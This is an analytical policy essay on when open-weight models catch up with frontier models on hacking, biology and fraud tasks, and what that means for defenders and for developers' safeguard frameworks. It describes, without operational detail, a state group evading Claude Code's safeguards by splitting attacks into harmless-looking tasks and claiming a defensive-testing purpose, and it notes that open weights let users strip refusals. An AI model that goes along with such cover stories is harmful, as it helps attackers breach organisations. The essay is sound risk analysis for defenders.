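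The closest comparison is between the two coding tests in CAISI's set. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing real software, DeepSeek scored 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 79%. On PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another language and which CAISI keeps private, the scores were 44% and 60%. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench the model scored 42% against 61% for Opus 4.8, and CAISI found it significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6.

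Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees the same thing in Kimi K3. In *Import AI 465*, he describes a brittleness that makes him suspect "benchmaxxing", or tuning to the tests at some cost to generalisation. This is his impression, not a measurement, and Anthropic competes with Kimi's developer, Moonshot.

A private test may also be harder, and hard tests show differences between models that score alike on easy ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model, dropped from 100% on ExploitBench to 39% on a version with newer flaws, so open models aren't the only ones that score lower on fresh problems. To isolate the effect of tuning, testers would have to write new questions as difficult as the public ones and check whether open models' scores fall more than closed models' scores. CAISI's results make tuning likely but don't meet that standard.

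Distillation could have a similar effect. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The article suggests this might explain the model's uneven abilities. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so training data made from Claude's answers would contain plenty of general knowledge and programming but few exploits.

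The idea is plausible, but nobody has tested it, and two facts count against it as a full explanation. GLM-5.2 was also far behind on PortBench, where it scored 42% against 80% for Claude Mythos Preview, and a filter for hacking requests should not block translation between programming languages. Z.ai then more than doubled its model's ExploitBench score in two months of further training, so whatever was missing was not hard to add. CAISI's results also include the score of 57.2 for Mythos Preview that had circulated on social media, so GLM-5.3's 54.4 was close to the best frontier result of April.

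If the distillation theory is right, researchers should find that models from developers who copy closed models are further behind on subjects the closed models refuse to discuss than on similar subjects they discuss freely. They should find no such pattern in models from developers who don't copy.

### Missing data, unskilled hands

An open developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data. If that worked, the model would reach parity on general scores on schedule but lag on the dangerous task. So far the evidence is discouraging, since OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss didn't noticeably weaken the model in biology. More thorough filtering might do better, but an attacker with the missing documents could restore some of the knowledge through further training. The clearest test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their data was filtered, give both the same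 further training on biology, and see whether the filtered one is still weaker.

In laboratory work, the limit on uplift may be the person using the model. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions, writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work. Yet in a real laboratory, novices with mid-2025 models completed the core tasks no more often than novices with only the internet.

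Lack of skill or materials mainly delays the harm, though people often give it as a reason for late parity. If the invented attack had a sixth stage that depended on the attacker's manual skill and succeeded 5% of the time whatever model he used, the chances of completing the whole task would fall to 0.9% and 0.4%. This half-point difference would fall inside almost any margin, so a trial would find the two models equal, and both nearly useless. The limit delays parity only if a better model helps people get round it, for instance by spotting a mistake in a photograph. To see whether it does, researchers would have to give the same novices models of increasing ability and check whether their laboratory results improve.

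Hacking has a similar limit. Epoch AI's attack on Firefox works only if someone visits the attacker's web page. Lambert (2026) observes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that finding the exploit is only one of several steps. An open model can match frontier models at that step, but the attacker still has to find victims by other means.

### Tasks that are already easy

Task parity can come early because of saturation, even if a single factor explains everything. The formula behind the general index shows how. For example, a frontier model might score 158 on the index and an open model 150, which was the average gap in early 2026, and the tasks might have a slope of 0.1.

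| Difficulty of the task | Frontier model succeeds | Open model succeeds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 98% | 95% | 3 points |
| 154 | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| 190 | 4% | 2% | 2 points |

The gap in ability is the same in every row. If parity means scoring within 5 points, the open model has reached it on the easy task but is far from it on the middle one. It has reached parity on the hardest task only because neither model can do it. An evaluator who reports that two models are equal should therefore say whether both succeed or both fail.

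High-school competition mathematics is now an easy task. In CAISI's July results, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 95% to 99% on three such tests, and three leading closed models scored 95% to 100%. On PortBench, the same open models scored a little over 40%, while the closed ones scored 61% to 80%.

A benchmark can saturate before the harmful task does. CyberGym scores bunch near the top, but hackers still have much to gain from better models. To show that a harmful task itself has saturated, researchers would have to plot success with real people against model ability and find that the curve flattens. Ordinary scams seem closest to this point. Willing models of very different sizes all persuaded simulated buyers to pay most of the time, and sending more messages makes up for weaker writing. But emails that people wrote for each recipient still beat those of open models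 by more than two to one. The evidence that fraud has saturated is therefore mixed, and it is weaker for single valuable targets than for mass messages.

### Training and tools after release

A developer can train a model heavily on one dangerous skill. GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes the jump in GLM-5.3's hacking scores to further training. The Next Web reports that Cisco has released Antares, a family of open-weight models that look for vulnerabilities in code. Training for persuasion made an open model small enough to run on a laptop as persuasive as a much larger closed one. These cases are good evidence that specialised training can move the date of parity by months.

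Frontier developers can also specialise their models. In November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model trained specifically to find exploitable vulnerabilities and develop fixes for them. If both sides specialise, open models may not gain on the frontier at all. An open model whose score rose sharply in one field while its general score hardly moved would be a sign of specialisation. The published figures for GLM-5.3 don't settle whether this happened, because the same further training may also have improved its general ability.

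Better tools change the date of parity on a task without any new model. In the invented attack, suppose someone publishes a program that helps the open model test and repair its exploits, raising its chance of success at that stage from 0.25 to 0.50. Its chance of completing the whole attack rises from 7% to 15%, close to the 17% that the frontier model had when it was new. If the open model came out in June and the program in September, the adaptation window closed in September without a new model release. Anyone who watched only new models and their scores would miss it.

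A larger budget has much the same effect. An attacker who can afford three independent attempts at the whole task with the open model has about a 21% chance of succeeding at least once, which is higher than the frontier model's chance in a single attempt. Open models are cheap enough to make this practical when a failed attempt doesn't alert the defenders.

Evidence for the effect of tools is thin and rests mainly on a single case from Booz Allen, in which an attack harness improved a closed model's performance. The same could in principle happen with an open model. Evaluators can detect the effect by keeping the weights fixed and repeating the test whenever a better harness appears. If the score rises, the original parity date was wrong for every attacker who now has the harness.

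### Help that the attacker can't get

Parity can also come earlier if the comparison is with the help an attacker actually receives, because safeguards can reduce the help the frontier model gives. An open release can then give attackers much more usable help even though the model is months behind the frontier.

The published evidence for this is strongest in hacking. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit-writing tasks from ExploitBench with its safeguards as released, and the model never refused. But it refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and a public jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. An attacker who presents the job as ordinary technical work may not need a jailbreak, and one who runs the weights himself can remove the refusals. Closed models can be much stricter, as SaferAI found with Opus 4.7.

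In biology, GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models that CAISI tested. CAISI scored compliance and detail but not accuracy, so an attacker may have gained less than the difference suggests. The effect is probably small for fraud, because closed models already gave criminals much of the help that an open model would. Gangs used ChatGPT directly, and one recent OpenAI model played a dishonest seller without a jailbreak.

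To measure the effect for any one harm, testers would need people of similar skill to attempt the same task with the closed model as released to the public and with the open model as an attacker would modify it. CAISI ran the American models it tested with system-level safeguards off to measure capability and on to measure refusals. It therefore has both parts of the comparison for the models, but not for people using them.

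## Whether the window closes when uplift is equal

The date of task parity matters to defenders only if it marks the end of the adaptation window. The argument that it does has four steps:

1. To cause a harm, an attacker has to complete particular tasks.
2. The help that attackers can actually get determines how long defenders have.
3. Widely available models determine what help attackers can get.
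4. So the window for a harm closes at task parity, when a widely available model gives the same uplift on those tasks as the frontier model that opened the window.

Each step is roughly right, but each needs some repair.

### Several routes to one harm

Attackers rarely care how they get the result they want. A thief who wants a company's designs can exploit a flaw in its server or trick an employee into giving up a password. Neither task is necessary, so the company can't use parity on exploit-writing alone to determine when the theft becomes practical.

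Estimating when a harm becomes practical requires a date for every route to it. A route becomes practical roughly when widely available models give enough help with its last remaining obstacle, and the harm becomes practical when the first route does. In the invented example below, dates are in months after the first frontier model that could do the whole job.

| Route | Help with getting in | Help with moving through the network | Route practical from |
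|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit a server | Month 9 | Month 5 | Month 9 |
| Trick an employee | Month 0 | Month 5 | Month 5 |

The last column shows the later of the two dates for each route. The harm becomes practical at the earliest date in that column, month 5. A defender who tracked only exploit-writing would expect to have nine months but would have only five. The rule is approximate because modest help with every step can make a route practical before any single step becomes easy.

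One recipient in ten already clicked on phishing emails written by open models, so intrusions that start with an email may become practical well before those that need a new exploit. These dates need to be tracked separately because the measured lags differ by months, which would not happen if a single general ability decided performance on every task.

### Slow attackers and missing materials

Attackers with access to a useful model may not use it at once, but they face fewer delays than companies do. Most technologies take years to change how organisations work. Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers behind the marginal risk framework, and Arvind Narayanan make this argument about AI and jobs, but in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute they decline to extend it to misuse. A company has to build products, change its workflows and satisfy regulators before it benefits from a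 new model, and an attacker can skip all of that. For example, the scam workers described earlier already used ChatGPT routinely, though cheap forced labour held back full automation.

How much a delay in adoption helps depends on the harm. Fraud losses add up over many criminals, so what matters is how quickly the typical gang adopts the capability. For an attack that could kill thousands, defenders have only as long as the fastest capable attacker takes. Defenders also can't assume that future delays will be as long as past ones, because one skilled group can package a model with its tools and publish the result for everyone else.

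Attackers' lack of interest is another possible limit, but it depends partly on what an attack costs. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) discusses hospitals, utilities and port authorities that have got by with weak security because skilled human attackers were scarce. As AI makes attacks cheaper, these organisations lose that protection. A criminal who had no reason to spend a month attacking a small hospital may be willing to do so if it takes only $50 and an evening.

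The objection is strongest in biology. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker there still needs materials, special equipment and practical skills that texts don't convey. If these obstacles hold, uplift on the whole task is close to zero even with a frontier model, and the window never opened. Whether they hold depends partly on defenders, since DNA synthesis companies can screen orders and governments can track dangerous materials. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* more generally treats a capability as acceptable or not depending on how resilient society is when the model comes out.

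The claim about the deadline therefore holds only in a weaker form. The help available to attackers determines the earliest date by which defenders need to be ready, but the attack may come later or never.

### Attackers who already use closed models

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed with high confidence to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about thirty organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the attackers got into a small number of them. The attackers split the work into small tasks that looked harmless and told the model it was helping a security firm with defensive testing.

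Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. This is a share of labour, not uplift. A state group employs its own hackers and might well have broken into the same organisations without AI. Its main gain was probably scale. If staff time limited the group, and people now did only 10–20% of the work, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. The model also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords that didn't work, so the gain was probably smaller.

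For this group, the window was shorter than the gap between closed and open models. A defender who relied on AISI's figure of a 6 to 10 month lag for open models of that period would have expected attacks of this kind in 2026.

One reply is that Claude Code counts as widely available here, because the attackers got past its safeguards. This keeps the claim that widely available models determine what help attackers can get, but "widely available" then means something different for each kind of attacker. A well-organised group that can invent a cover story and manage many accounts may get a frontier model's help almost at once, while a novice may have to wait for an open model. States can also train their own models or steal someone else's, which shortens the window further.

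The two kinds of access still differ. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September, banned accounts over the following ten days as it identified them, and notified the affected organisations. Nobody could have done that if the group had downloaded an open model and run it on its own machines. For some harms, then, it makes sense to estimate both the date when capable attackers can get help that the developer can observe and cut off, and the later date when anyone can get help that nobody can cut off.

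### Defenders with newer models

By the time an open model matches last spring's frontier model, defenders have this autumn's frontier model, so they may stay ahead even though attackers have the capabilities that once seemed dangerous. Automated tools for finding software flaws are a precedent. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it crash. Kapoor and Narayanan note that these tools have long outperformed unaided people and that anyone can download them, yet they became mainly defensive, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that earlier transitions were painful, and that for a time fifteen-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

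Finding a flaw protects only the people who install the fix. In a hypothetical example, an open model could exploit 100 flaws in a widely used program, and defenders with a newer model have already found and fixed 95 of them. A well-run company has installed each fix on 98% of its machines, so its average machine still has 5 + 95 × 0.02, or about 7, of the flaws. A hospital has installed each fix on 40% of its machines, so its average machine still has 5 + 95 × 0.60, or 62. The defenders' newer model has reduced the company's exposure by 93% and the hospital's by 38%.

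The hospital may have good reasons for updating slowly. Ee and Kraprayoon mention the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted airports in 2024, the kind of failure careful testing is meant to prevent. But slow updates leave machines open to attacks built from published fixes, like those on Firefox. Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want governments to not just widen access to frontier models but also decide which defenders to help first, pay for tools that suit those defenders' systems, and send engineers to install them. One American programme is spending more than $40 million on patching tools for hospitals.

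Newer models help defenders less against harms other than hacking. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) suggest in *The Next Mythos Moments* that a few weeks' head start might have been enough for the software companies that got Mythos early, while vaccines and stockpiles of equipment take far longer. Defenders who continue to have better models than attackers can therefore limit the harm from hacking after task parity, at least in organisations that install fixes quickly. This is less reassuring in biology, where defenders with a better model still have to manufacture and distribute vaccines and equipment.

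### Practical before parity, or never

Open models can make a harm practical while still providing less uplift than the frontier model chosen for comparison. The relevant comparison is with the first model that made the harm practical, but developers can't always tell which model that was. Two models can also provide equal uplift without any danger, for example when a novice can't finish the laboratory work with either one.

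The argument should therefore conclude that the window closes when a widely available model first gives an attacker enough uplift to make the harm practical.

Trials with people take months to run and publish, so a defender who waits for one may not learn that the window has closed until long afterward. General benchmark scores usually arrive within days or weeks of a release, so if an open model suddenly gains ten points on a general index, that is a good reason to test it on dangerous tasks.

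General scores give an early warning only for tasks on which open models take longer to catch up than they do in general. They may give a late warning for ordinary written fraud, because weaker models already seem good enough for it. A defender could estimate when open models will make a harm practical by adding the shortest plausible lag for that kind of task to the date a frontier model first did so. Quick automated tests of each new open model can then correct the estimate.

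### Safeguards and other developers' models

If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, safeguards on a closed model prevent less harm, and a frontier developer may want to relax them. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lets the company adjust the safeguards it requires in an area if another frontier developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

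The clause works area by area, so a rival's lead in general ability wouldn't trigger it. But the levels are so broad that a model that has just reached High in hacking is in the same level as one close to Critical, which might help an attacker far more. The requirement to stay more protective than the other developer is also easy to meet if the rival model is open-weight, because its users can remove its safeguards and almost any filter on OpenAI's servers would be more protective than that. The decision therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk.

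That judgement should cover every kind of attacker. In the invented break-in table, the open model had caught up for experts but not for novices. If a developer relaxed its safeguards because experts had nothing left to gain, it would give novices another 12 points of uplift.

The clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September 2026, when *Path to Astra* placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for hacking. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had begun preparing a new version of the framework, so the wording may change. Fraud falls outside the framework because OpenAI decided that the risks of AI persuasion don't meet its definition of severe harm.

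The first version of Anthropic's policy was stricter and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post that appears to be by an Anthropic employee, says the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

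Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its protections against novices seeking chemical or biological weapons are in the first group. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve them, and the text contains no exception for when an open model catches up.

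Anthropic may still argue that a model adds little to the risk already posed by other companies' models. If it relies partly on that argument when the industry-wide risk is high, it has to publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total.

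For novel chemical and biological weapons, the policy's example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Comparing against this fixed baseline reveals gradual gains that a baseline updated with the latest open models would hide.

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which it has since revised, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. That condition concerns other developers' precautions, so it could apply even if no rival model had reached parity on any dangerous task.

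For planning, AISI treats its estimate of the lag in hacking as the time defenders have to prepare. This is close to what the argument supports, because AISI compares models on hacking tasks rather than on general scores. But AISI has in mind defenders who can use the best closed systems. A port authority without access to those systems, or without staff who could use them, has the same number of months to prepare but can do much less in that time.

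### The cost of getting the date wrong

Whether it is worse to declare parity too early or too late depends on who is declaring it.

| Decision | Parity declared too early | Parity declared too late |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital decides when its defences must be ready | It spends money sooner than it needed to | Attackers get the capability before the hospital is ready |
| A developer decides whether to relax safeguards | It gives attackers help they couldn't get elsewhere | Honest users go without help that attackers already have |
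| A government decides whether to keep restricting access | It drops a restriction that was still delaying attackers | It keeps a restriction that mostly hinders honest users |

Suppose that the probability of parity, given the evidence so far, is p. A decision-maker who wants the lowest expected cost should act as though parity has arrived when

p > (cost of declaring too early) / (cost of declaring too early + cost of declaring too late)

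If acting too late would be twenty times as bad for the hospital as acting too early, it should act once p exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. If acting too early would be twenty times as bad for the developer as acting too late, it should wait until p exceeds 20/21, or about 95%. When p is 40%, the hospital should prepare and the developer should keep its safeguards, even if they agree on what the evidence shows.

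If a developer wrongly concludes that open models have caught up and removes its safeguards, attackers can use its model, and the window closes because of the mistake. Under its framework, OpenAI considers the risk from other companies' models when judging whether safeguards are sufficient, so one company's error could make the next company's safeguards look less necessary. A closed developer can restore its filters, but an open developer that publishes weights on the same mistaken grounds can't retrieve them.

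Declaring parity too late does harm too. Ee and Kraprayoon list three drawbacks of restricting access to a frontier model: people wait longer for its benefits, outsiders can't easily check the developer's claims about it, and organisations without access fall behind those that have it. Safeguards can also hinder security researchers who would otherwise find and fix flaws.

Events in June 2026 show how hard these decisions are under pressure. Leicht and Phillips-Robins report that the US government set up a voluntary process for reviewing new models, then less than two weeks later banned access to Mythos worldwide and barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model. It lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. The ban on Mythos followed the discovery of a vulnerability that Anthropic claimed many openly available models shared. Even if Anthropic was right, a shared vulnerability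 wouldn't establish parity, because the same weakness in a less capable model gives attackers less help. Officials needed to know what an attacker could do with Mythos but not with the other models.

If defenders choose measures that are useful anyway, the money isn't wasted if parity comes a year later than expected. DNA screening and disease surveillance also help against natural outbreaks and attackers who don't use AI, and faster software updates also protect hospitals from ordinary criminals. Being a few months late can matter much more than being early. Ee and Kraprayoon wrote in June 2026 that open models had tended to trail by about eight months, but AISI's comparison that summer found lags of four and five months on short hacking tasks. A defender who had planned for eight months would have lost up to half of that preparation time.

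The longer a defence takes to build, the less precisely the defender needs to know the date of parity. The latest safe time to start is the date when the frontier model makes the harm practical, plus the length of the window, minus the time needed to build the defence. With a five-month window, a software company that needs six weeks to fix its products can start three and a half months after the frontier model appears. A country that needs two years to build up stockpiles and disease surveillance has to start 19 months before the model appears. A two-month error in the date of parity could ruin the software company's plan but would barely affect the country's. The country needs a forecast of when frontier models will first give dangerous uplift, which is why Toner counts better forecasting as a way to lengthen the adaptation buffer.
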